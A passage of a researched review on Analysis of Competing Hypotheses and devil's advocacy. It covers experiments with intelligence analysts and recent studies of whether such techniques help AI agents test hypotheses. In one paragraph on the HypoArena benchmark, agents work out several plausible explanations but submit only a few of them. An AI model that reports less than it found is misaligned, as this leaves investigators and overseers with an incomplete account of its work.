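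The researchers then averaged the recalibrated answers across analysts, tribe by tribe. Averaging all 50 analysts' answers reduced the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original figure. They also drew simulated groups of different sizes from the 50 and found that averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of the gain.

These percentages make the corrected answers sound better than they were. Someone who answered 25 percent for every tribe would have had an error of about 13 points, and someone who ignored the captive's characteristics and gave the population shares would have had an error of about 10. Even after two rounds of statistical correction, the answers of fifty trained analysts were barely more accurate than the population shares. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' answers,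 because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. But larger groups of analysts came steadily closer to the correct order of the tribes, which didn't happen with random answers, so the analysts must have had some real information that averaging brought out.

Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts performed slightly worse here than a plain average. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found support for the idea that coherence can identify better judges, but also found cases in which weighting by coherence reduces accuracy. Plain averaging is easier to defend until an agency has data from its own analysts.

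Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) reached similar results in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, where mock analysts judged the probability of three hypotheses before and after using a technique. ACH made their judgments less coherent and no more accurate. A method that broke Bayes' theorem into separate steps didn't improve accuracy either, so replacing ACH with something mathematically sounder may not be enough if people have to work through it by hand. Recalibration and averaging again brought large gains. Averaged judgments were more accurate when people made them before using ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size.

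The same experiment tested for double counting. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the duplication more obvious.

Outside the laboratory, US intelligence agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts make forecasts and can see the combined estimate. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Stastny and Lehner in which the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional ones on the same questions. Mandel (2019), who himself recommends aggregation, later urged some scepticism about how far the market had outperformed ordinary analysis and whether pooling judgments was the reason. Both corrections, recalibration and aggregation, also require analysts to state numbers, and recalibration requires information about how the hypotheses are related, for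 instance that exactly one of them is true.

### Evidence from unreliable sources

Analysts often work from a source of uncertain reliability who calls something "likely", and seldom have exact figures, such as 90 percent of a tribe being under 40. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports an experiment closer to this situation. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited through an online panel, to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists.

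Each case included a background check that described one explanation as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each claim came with NATO's letter and number grades for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade. The ACH group then read a one-slide introduction and worked through a version of the weighted PARC procedure. The control group went straight to estimating the probabilities.

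The cases had no true answer, so the experiment could only measure coherence. It did this in several ways:

- In both groups, the probabilities of the two explanations added up to more than 100 percent, by 13 to 21 points on average. ACH made no significant difference.
- The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs in which the evidence for the two explanations changed places. The probabilities should have changed places too, but they differed by 22 points on average in the ACH group and 18 in the control group. This difference was small and on the border of statistical significance.
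- Immediately after giving their probabilities, participants chose an explanation. Their choice agreed with their own probabilities only 74 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.
- Karvetski and Mandel used each participant's own reading of the phrases and grades to calculate what Bayes' theorem implied. ACH users came no closer to it than the others. Both groups were too cautious, and stayed 13 points from an even chance on average when their own readings justified 33.

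The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's claim shouldn't change the participant's view of the suspect. In the matrices, such claims still had about a third of the effect of a claim the participant considered certain.

These results answer the complaint that earlier tests relied on neat percentages. They do less to answer a complaint about training, since the participants weren't analysts and got only a one-slide introduction. Their choices also agreed poorly with their own probabilities, so some of them may not have been paying much attention, which would make any benefit of ACH harder to detect.

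### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH to stop people from favouring the explanation they already believe, so accuracy on a probability puzzle may seem the wrong test. The oldest experiment on this question appears in two papers titled *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a technical report by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) and an article by Lehner and Adelman (2008). Its 24 participants, some of them with experience of analysis, received evidence in stages, and the later evidence supported a hypothesis that the earlier evidence had contradicted. The researchers measured bias by how strongly participants' confidence in their first hypothesis predicted their interpretation of later evidence.

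ACH reduced this bias among the inexperienced participants but not among the experienced ones, partly because the experienced ones had shown less of it initially. It didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses. With only 24 people across four conditions, the difference between novices and experts could be due to chance. Dhami and colleagues add that some participants in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it. Still, it is plausible that a technique for reducing a bias most helps people who have that bias, and a larger trial could easily test this.

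In 2016, Martha Whitesmith ran an experiment based on a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons, a case that fits ACH's purpose much better than tribes or graffiti. She found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effects of the order in which evidence arrives. In a note on her published results, she points out that many well-known studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants and did not necessarily lack statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect). She is right that a small sample can reveal a large effect, but finding no effect in a small sample doesn't rule out a modest one.

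*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found a similar result among law students. The 191 participants read about a criminal suspect and chose which further questions to ask. Half had learned ACH, and the rest had received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. Neither group showed the bias that ACH is meant to correct, and only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using its matrix.

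Analysts may be less prone to confirmation bias than Heuer feared. In a study in the Netherlands, researchers gave 62 military analysts and officer cadets matrices that already marked each of 12 items of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each of two hypotheses. The researchers arranged the marks so that participants' choices on two problems would show how they combined the evidence. About 66 percent balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Two further problems varied the credibility of the evidence. Almost everyone who balanced the evidence changed their answer accordingly, but only a third of those who relied solely on contrary evidence did. That group had just nine people, too few for a reliable estimate.

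This finding concerns only one form of confirmation bias. The participants had no favourite hypothesis to defend, and they didn't have to find the evidence or decide what it meant. An analyst who has told a minister that Country A is only holding an exercise might interpret an ambiguous photograph as evidence of an exercise, and then combine the marks without bias. The Dutch participants also saw everything in ACH-style matrices, so nobody knows how they would have handled the same material as ordinary text.

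A companion experiment compared three layouts with 161 students and staff at a British university. Participants saw similar evidence in the usual ACH matrix, in a matrix turned on its side with one row per hypothesis, or as text. Those with the sideways matrix were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, while the usual matrix showed no such advantage. Participants were about equally sensitive to the credibility of the evidence in all three layouts. Turning a table on its side is easy, so the result is worth testing with analysts, but the experiment used only one problem.

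### Short tasks, brief training and lone analysts

Defenders of ACH can fairly say that none of these experiments resembles several weeks' work on a difficult country. Mandel and colleagues answer that real problems are less clear, and they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This answer is convincing for the rule that combines the evidence, because the rule discards the same information however many reports there are. It is less convincing for the matrix, which is meant to relieve the analyst's memory. Three items of evidence and two hypotheses don't strain anyone's memory, and even 12 items and four hypotheses fit on a page. The US government's guide recommends ACH for large amounts of data, but no experiment described here tested it on them.

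Half a day of training is probably realistic for a busy agency, but people who had used ACH for years might apply it more consistently. The Lehner experiment gives little reason to expect experience to help, though, since its experienced participants gained nothing from ACH.

Heuer also recommended ACH for groups, but nearly all the experiments tested people working alone. Dhami and colleagues describe one exception from 2008, in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every kind of group, and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but it suggests that the choice of members matters whatever the procedure.

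Mandel co-wrote the 2024 review and took part in three of the six experiments it covers. Whitesmith, the Lehner team and the researchers who tested law students worked separately and also found little or no benefit, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one laboratory. A large trial by people who believe in ACH would still be valuable. The publication list accompanying the paper by Dhami and colleagues runs to 2026 but includes no newer trial of ACH.

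### Benefits that nobody measured

The researchers supplied all the hypotheses in the tribe and graffiti experiments, so those experiments couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of more, which may be its most important use. Dhami and colleagues also describe a small experiment in which researchers counted the hypotheses that 27 junior engineers generated. ACH had no consistent advantage over two other techniques, but neither of those was a way of testing hypotheses, and no group worked without a technique.

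The experiments also left out the people who read an analysis. Heuer thought ACH especially suitable for controversial questions, where analysts want an audit trail of what they considered. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that analysis of this kind allows professional reviews, which can improve the individual analyst and the wider process. A method could be worth using for this reason even if it did not improve the first draft.

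The written work of the 50 British analysts offers some support to both sides. Nine of the 25 in the ACH group reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices, so a reviewer who trusted the matrix would have been misled about how they got there. But the mismatch was on paper, where a reviewer could have found it. A direct test would be to give reviewers flawed analyses, some with a matrix and some without, and count how many errors they catch.

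## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses help AI agents?

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In one set of multiple-choice tests, an ACH prompt raised average accuracy by about two points but made the strongest model worse on the hardest test. When 15 models could choose from a library of structured techniques that included ACH, some improved, others got worse, and the average barely changed. Language models tend to test their hypotheses in the one-sided way that worried Heuer. But they also have trouble working out what each hypothesis predicts, and ACH doesn't help with that, because an agent must already know those predictions to fill in the matrix.

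### How models test a guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" may try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times, and grow surer of a wrong answer. Trying 1-2-10, which breaks the guessed rule, would expose the mistake. The six people whose first answer was right had run 1.79 tests that broke their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

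In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this game for language models and tested eleven, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each model played 80 games of 45 turns. Each game started with a triple that fitted four different rules, and the model then alternated between guessing the hidden rule and testing a new triple. Every model tested more triples that fitted its guess than triples that didn't, with 0.14 to 0.72 non-fitting triples for each fitting one. The models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, and those that tested more non-fitting triples tended to find it more often.

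Two prompts borrowed from research on people reduced the bias. With the first, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. With the second, it had to give two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reason at length before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. Among the five that answer straight away, the first prompt raised the average from 19 to 25 percent, but the second lowered it to 13 percent.

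Later psychologists objected that a test isn't necessarily biased just because it fits one's guess. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess and refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were mostly broad. One-sided testing also can't fully explain failure. When one model, Qwen3-32B, used extended reasoning, its testing became more one-sided (its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14), but its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent.

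The habit of looking for counterexamples can also be trained into a model. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small model on its own transcripts from the "opposites" prompt. The model then did better even without the prompt, on a different puzzle and when retrying mathematics problems it had got wrong. A larger model gained little on the mathematics problems.

### Agents that find the evidence and don't use it

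A number game offers almost no evidence to interpret. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a task closer to an investigation. Each simulated organism had 20 invented genes and a single hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, turning genes up, down or off and observing three visible traits. It then had to name the fault, and then propose a repair.

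The agents were much better at repairing organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55 percent of them. Changing a gene further down the chain can make up for a fault elsewhere, so a wrong diagnosis may still lead to a successful repair.

In 43 of the 60 organisms used in the study, a wrong explanation fitted the first symptoms but some available experiment could rule it out. Agents ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before committing to a diagnosis. Of these, 24.1 percent could separate the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2 percent for random choices. The agents couldn't be expected to get close to 100 percent, because they didn't know the true fault, but they could have picked experiments on which their own candidate explanations disagreed. They seem to have done so only a little more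 often than chance.

In 91 percent of sessions, the agent ran at least one experiment that distinguished the true fault from an alternative, usually with plenty of its budget left. It got the diagnosis right in only 30 percent of those sessions, so poor choice of experiments was not the main problem. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result favoured the real fault. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named G008 as the fault, although its repair worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

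To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed all seven models the same records and varied how much help came with them:

| What the model received | Correct answers, range across models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
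| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out for themselves what evidence each cause would produce.

This matters for ACH because an analyst has to answer that question to fill in each cell of the matrix. To mark "no call-up of reservists" as inconsistent with an invasion, for example, the analyst must first decide whether an invading country would call up its reservists. ACH at least makes an AI agent consider the question, which might help, but an agent that answers it badly will produce a neat matrix full of wrong marks.

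Step 4, in which the analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, may go wrong too. When two causes predicted practically the same result, the models recognised only 30 to 53 percent of the time that the result could not distinguish between them. Usually they picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result. A model that filled in a matrix this way would treat noise as diagnostic evidence.

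These organisms are artificial and several of the models are old, so the exact figures won't apply to newer agents working on real cases. The order of difficulty in the table is more likely to hold, since every model was less accurate without the predictions.

### Twelve techniques on 988 cases

The experiments on human analysts did not settle whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested this in AI models. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases built from research papers, company filings, write-ups of computer failures and official accident reports. AI agents removed each document's conclusions and kept the facts. The model under test then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and provide either support for them or a way to check them. Scientific cases required a single hypothesis, and the others required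 a list.

Fifteen models worked through all the cases in two ways. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it could choose from a library of 12 techniques and run several in sequence, each building on the last. The library included brainstorming, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and a version of ACH.

Since the cases have no single right answer, another AI model judged the hypotheses. It compared two sets at a time, in both orders, and picked the better one. Zhong and colleagues turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. Every competitor starts at 1500, and the higher-rated of two is more likely to win. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were about 360 points apart, so a change of 90 points is about a quarter of that range.

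| Model | Answering directly | With the techniques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | 1396 | +88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | 1461 | +26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | 1652 | +7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | 1629 | +6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | 1493 | −44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | 1586 | −58 |

Scores rose for nine of the 15 models and fell for six, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Over the full set, a model's initial strength had almost no relation to how much it gained, although the table might suggest that the techniques help weak models and hurt strong ones. A builder would therefore have to test the techniques on the particular model. Working through several techniques also takes more computing than answering directly, so a model whose score stays the same has used more computing for the same result.

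The results also varied by subject. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models did better in safety investigations, but 13 did worse in biomedical science.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of the losses came from what they call candidate compression. In several of the records they inspected, an agent had worked out a number of plausible explanations but submitted only a few of them. This does the most harm when the task is to give investigators a wide choice. It may not explain the biomedical results, because those cases asked for a single hypothesis. Perhaps the agents there put effort into alternatives instead of developing one idea well.

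HypoArena tests the whole library of techniques, and the models chose which ones to use, so we can't tell from its ratings how much ACH contributed. The ratings also measure how well-argued the hypotheses looked to a judge, so a persuasive list could win without containing the true cause. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judge in finance but agreed with it much less in biomedical science, so the losses there are less reliable evidence.

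### A prompt and a trained judge

*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did test ACH separately. Several agents answer a multiple-choice question independently, and a decision agent reads the answers and picks one. Such an agent is usually just told to decide. In *AgentCDM*, it was told to list the hypotheses, collect the evidence, fill in a matrix, review the marks for bias, choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and then challenge that choice before settling on it.

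The experiment used five models and three tests of general knowledge and science. Working alone, the models averaged 65.9 percent. Voting on the answers made practically no difference, and neither did a decision agent with the plain instruction, which averaged 66.0 percent. With the ACH prompt, the average was 67.9 percent.

Nearly all of this gain came from the two easier tests. On the hardest, MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the average rose by only 0.1 points. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, fell from 69.0 percent alone to 64.2 percent with ACH. When it was simply asked to decide, it scored 71.2 percent, seven points higher than with ACH.

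It isn't clear why a strong model lost so much. ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against an answer may have hurt it, because a model that knows the right answer must then ignore its good evidence for that answer. Or the long procedure may have given it more chances to make mistakes. Mistral 7B, the weakest model on that test, also lost a point, so a model's strength doesn't fully explain the losses.

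Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to be a better decision agent. In the first stage, they rewarded it for correct answers and for following the ACH steps, which a program checked by matching patterns in the text. In the second, they gradually replaced the full ACH instructions with a simpler version and rewarded reasoning that merely resembled the procedure.

| Version of the decision agent | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
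|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.5% |
| First stage only (strict ACH) | 49.4% |
| Second stage only | 52.1% |
| Both stages | 65.2% |

After strict training in ACH, the model scored lower than it did with a plain prompt, on this test and the other two. It improved greatly only after it was free to depart from the steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first stage teaches sound reasoning and the second teaches flexibility. That is plausible, but the model was also practising multiple-choice questions and earning rewards for right answers throughout. The jump to 65.2 is evidence for ACH only if the plain-prompt version had equal practice.

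These results are weak evidence about intelligence work. The models are old, and the best of them was GPT-4. More importantly, a multiple-choice question lists its hypotheses and usually provides no documents to weigh. The "evidence" in the matrix is whatever the models remember or argue, so they can enter a false belief as fact. ACH might do better on conflicting reports, which is what Heuer designed it for. But Mandel and colleagues gave human analysts clear evidence to weigh and found no improvement from ACH.

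### Filling in a matrix automatically

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, show how software can take over the whole matrix. Their draft of May 2026 contained no results for the method, and no later version seems to have appeared, so it is useful only as an illustration. A language model first lists indicators, meaning things that news reports might mention and that would be more likely under one hypothesis than another. It then rates how strongly each indicator points to each hypothesis, from −1 to 1, and how clearly each retrieved article reports each indicator, from 0 to 1. A formula combines the ratings:

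score of a hypothesis = sum over all articles and indicators of (weight of the indicator × how clearly the article reports it × how strongly it points to the hypothesis)

The weight is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses, so an indicator that points equally to all of them gets a weight of zero. This does the work of Heuer's step 4. With invented ratings for the brigades on Country A's border, the calculation looks like this:

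| Indicator | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff | Weight | Clarity, summed over articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks near the border | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Stocks of blood | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No call-up of reservists | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

The tanks don't affect the scores, although both articles mention them. The blood adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 to the invasion score, and the missing call-up subtracts about 0.1, leaving 0.3. The exercise and bluff hypotheses each score −0.1, so the program picks invasion.

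Unlike Heuer's count, this score includes supporting evidence. But it still has no prior and counts a copied report as new evidence. If a third article copies the report about the blood, the invasion score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The program returns only its top choice, without a probability. Aperstein and colleagues estimate that the basic version costs about 20 times as much per question as asking the model directly, and about 60 times as much with an optional last stage in which one agent argues for each hypothesis and a judge chooses one.

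*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an option Heuer mentioned but didn't pursue, putting probabilities in the cells. Many AI forecasting systems have a model read all the evidence and produce one forecast, which can hide how each item affected the result. LEAP instead elicits likelihoods from the model and aggregates them. This still depends on the model's ability to work out what to expect under each outcome, which Gogleva and colleagues found difficult for models.

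A person can also read the matrix and draw the conclusion. In an example from *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst wrote two opposing five-year judgments about how far the country could reduce its dependence on China for magnets. The software retrieved evidence and marked each piece as for or against each judgment. Neither judgment had good support, and most of the evidence described problems that both sides accepted. From the matrix and the sources, the analyst could see that the answer depended on how fast domestic or allied factories could expand. This is a demonstration and not a trial, but it illustrates the most defensible use of ACH, which is to show that a lot of apparently supporting evidence can leave the question open.

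### Hiding the first theory

All these methods ask an agent to be fair to several hypotheses after it has seen which one somebody favours. Another approach is to withhold that information. Riddell and colleagues, whose work inspired the design described below, analysed 48,000 simulated investigations of computer failures. They found that an agent rarely changed its mind after forming an early theory or picking up a hint from its instructions, even when later results contradicted that theory or hint.

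In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to investigate software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each investigation starts from a short ticket, whose writer sometimes suggests a cause. Experienced operators notice things that aren't in the logs, but they can also be wrong. So the first agent rewrites the symptoms in neutral language for all the agents and passes the suspected cause to just one analyst agent, which must look for evidence both for and against it.

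Up to four other analysts work in parallel without seeing the theory. One might build a tree of possible faults while another traces the code. Each must record evidence against its own hypotheses or state that it found none. The system then merges overlapping hypotheses and ranks them, giving extra weight to those that several analysts reached separately. Human teams can do something similar, but only with people who haven't already heard the theory. This is easier to arrange with agents, because each can work in a separate session that never contained it.

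Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past failures with known causes. They compared it with a single agent that had the same model, tools and access to the code.

| | Agent team | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three hypotheses | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first hypothesis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per failure | $8.69 | $0.94 |

An agent can find the right file without explaining the failure. Two engineers read the team's top three hypotheses for each case. One accepted at least one as correct in nine cases, and the other in only four. They didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so it's unclear whether the team's were better.

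In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit drove onto the edge of a ramp in some test runs. The reporter had noticed it briefly going too fast and blamed the speed control. The single agent's three hypotheses all followed this theory and were all wrong, which is the danger the design is meant to avoid. An analyst on the team worked from a neutral description that kept the observation about speed and left out only the reporter's explanation. The analyst discovered that the extra speed had switched off the truck's search for dangerous ground.

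However, the ranking put this hypothesis third, because only one analyst had found it. Rewarding agreement can bury a correct minority view.

Two other cases show why the system keeps the reporter's theory and has an analyst check it. In one, only that analyst produced a hypothesis that both engineers gave the highest mark. In the other, the theory was mistaken, but the analyst found the real defect while looking for evidence against it.

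The experiment compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much hiding the theory contributed. The team also had several methods of analysis, a separate ranking step and about nine times the single agent's budget. Only six of the 12 tickets contained a theory, and Seegers and colleagues found just one in which it clearly misled the single agent. With so few cases, a difference of two could easily be luck. A direct test would run the same team twice on a larger set of tickets, once with the theory hidden from most of the analysts and once with it visible to all of them. This would take little extra compute, since hiding the theory adds only one agent to each investigation.

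## When does a devil's advocate help a human group?

A devil's advocate is most useful in a group that would otherwise agree too easily, especially if some members already have doubts. In several experiments, groups with an appointed critic wrote better plans than groups that sought consensus. But a critic who really disagreed improved other people's thinking more than one who was playing a role, even when both used the same words. No critic can do much if the person in charge doesn't respond.

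### From sainthood to the war of October 1973

In 1587 the Catholic Church gave an official the job of arguing against every candidate for sainthood. He might claim that the candidate's miracles were frauds, while God's advocate argued in favour. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth points out in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) that this was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades or even centuries. The Church dropped the traditional role when it streamlined the process in 1983, but it still wanted criticism. When it considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud and didn't have to be assigned to argue against her.

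Intelligence agencies took up the idea after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate had thought war unlikely. Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, describes how a commission of inquiry blamed the government's reliance on that one directorate and recommended stronger analysis in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry. The directorate also gained a devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely"), but kept responsibility for the national assessment.

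A shortage of dissent may not have been the problem. In an interview with Milshtein (2026) in *50 years and one day*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says that many people inside military intelligence warned of the danger in 1973 and that its head, Eli Zeira, ignored them. If so, an appointed critic was an odd remedy, because Zeira already had many real critics.

US agencies also failed to foresee the war. On the day it began, a CIA bulletin reported that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. William Colby, who had become Director of Central Intelligence a month earlier, wanted a mechanism that would automatically challenge the prevailing view among analysts. A staff memo predicted that everyone would want one but would argue over the details.

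In January 1974, one of Colby's staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff, then suggested attaching a clearly labelled artificial dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year. The staff spent much of 1974 asking senior managers about a permanent procedure, and most disliked the idea. They argued that criticism works best early, among the analysts themselves, and that many papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. Some thought the role would push people into increasingly extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the agencies had no grounds to believe.

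By February 1975 the plan had shrunk to occasionally appointing a senior officer as devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on it.

The attempt failed largely because it needed approval from the managers it would have inconvenienced. The staff wrote that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to make a difference. Supporters also disagreed about the purpose. Richard Shryock, who led the staff's inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted someone to alert analysts to what they had overlooked, whereas Graham's artificial dissent would have gone to the readers. Nobody compared estimates written with and without a devil's advocate, so we can learn more from the episode about bureaucracy than about whether the role works. A review panel took on some of this work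 in 1977. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post, and the CIA set up a separate challenge team, only after another failure, the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How the role is supposed to work

Suppose an intelligence cell has drafted a paper concluding that Country A's brigades are on the border for an exercise, and the leader asks one analyst to attack it. The hoped-for effect has four steps:

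1. The advocate asks why an exercise would need stocks of blood. A colleague who had privately wondered about this can now agree without being the first to object.
2. With the agreement broken, people suggest other explanations, such as an invasion or a bluff.
3. The cell looks harder at the evidence, and someone asks how anyone knows that Country A hasn't called up its reservists.
4. The cell revises its judgment, perhaps raising the probability of an invasion from 5 to 20 percent.

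The process can fail at any step. People may think of more explanations but keep their original estimate, or replace it with a worse one. An experiment that counts ideas therefore tests only the second step, and researchers have to evaluate the decision itself to find out whether the group decided better.

A devil's advocate needs only one plan to criticize, while in dialectical inquiry, a related method from business planning, two sides argue for complete rival plans. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, saw this as the fundamental difference between the methods and suggested that criticism alone might bring the same benefits without the work of writing a second plan.

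| | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A draft concludes that Country A is holding an exercise | The same draft |
| Challenge | A critic attacks the draft's assumptions | A second group writes a full paper arguing for an invasion, from opposite assumptions |
| Resolution | The authors repair the draft or abandon it | Both groups debate, agree on which assumptions survive and write a joint judgment |
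| Main risk | The cell has a damaged draft and nothing to replace it | The cell treats the two papers as the only choices and forgets about a bluff |

### Experiments on group planning

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran a laboratory experiment comparing devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups that used either method made better recommendations and stated better assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together, which matters to a manager who needs the same people to carry out the plan.

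Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations than their own members had managed on average, while consensus groups did not. The explanation may be that conflict helped the groups use what their members already knew. Still, a group could beat its average member just by adopting its best member's plan. The recommendations were also judged only on the quality of the written plans, which nobody carried out to see whether they worked.

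Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Reversing the 1986 result, the groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, although they took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry led to a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. The players also liked it best, unlike participants in earlier experiments.

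Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while studies inside organisations favour dialectical inquiry. Experiments are normally better at separating cause from effect, because a firm that argues out two full plans may have unusually committed leaders who might have done well with any method. But Fjermestad notes that leadership plays a clear part in the studies of organisations and is missing from the experiments. The experiments therefore leave out something that could decide whether a challenge has any effect.

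Some of the support for devil's advocacy comes from people who weren't working in a group. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Charles Schwenk, which found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who weren't. Much of the early research had each participant learn to predict a result from several imperfect clues, a task that is easy to score. Someone who reads a critique and then answers alone has no colleagues to offend, so these results are evidence that criticism improves scrutiny, but they don't show whether it helps a nervous colleague speak up. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether the experiments had implemented the two methods properly.

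### Sincere and assigned dissent

Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic has the same effect as a sincere one. In her first experiment, groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They sat at one table with partitions between them and communicated by computer, but the researchers had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured an award below $150,000 and learned that two of the others agreed. In some groups the last member agreed too. In other groups that member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or, with identical arguments, because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

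Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The latter seem to have used the exercise to convince themselves that they had been right.

One possible reason was that nobody knew what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections in four versions of the experiment:

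| The dissenter | Did the experimenter ask her to object? | What the others knew about her real view |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | No | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate | Yes | Nothing |
| Devil's advocate | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Devil's advocate | Yes | She believed what she argued |

Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. Asking the advocate to object removed the benefit regardless of what participants knew about her beliefs, even when they knew she meant what she said.

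Both experiments isolate the effect of the assignment very well, but neither shows that anyone made better decisions. Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and a person who lists nine solutions may still choose a bad one. Balanced thinking isn't always more accurate either. If the low award was fair, thinking hard about a high one could have led people to the wrong conclusion.

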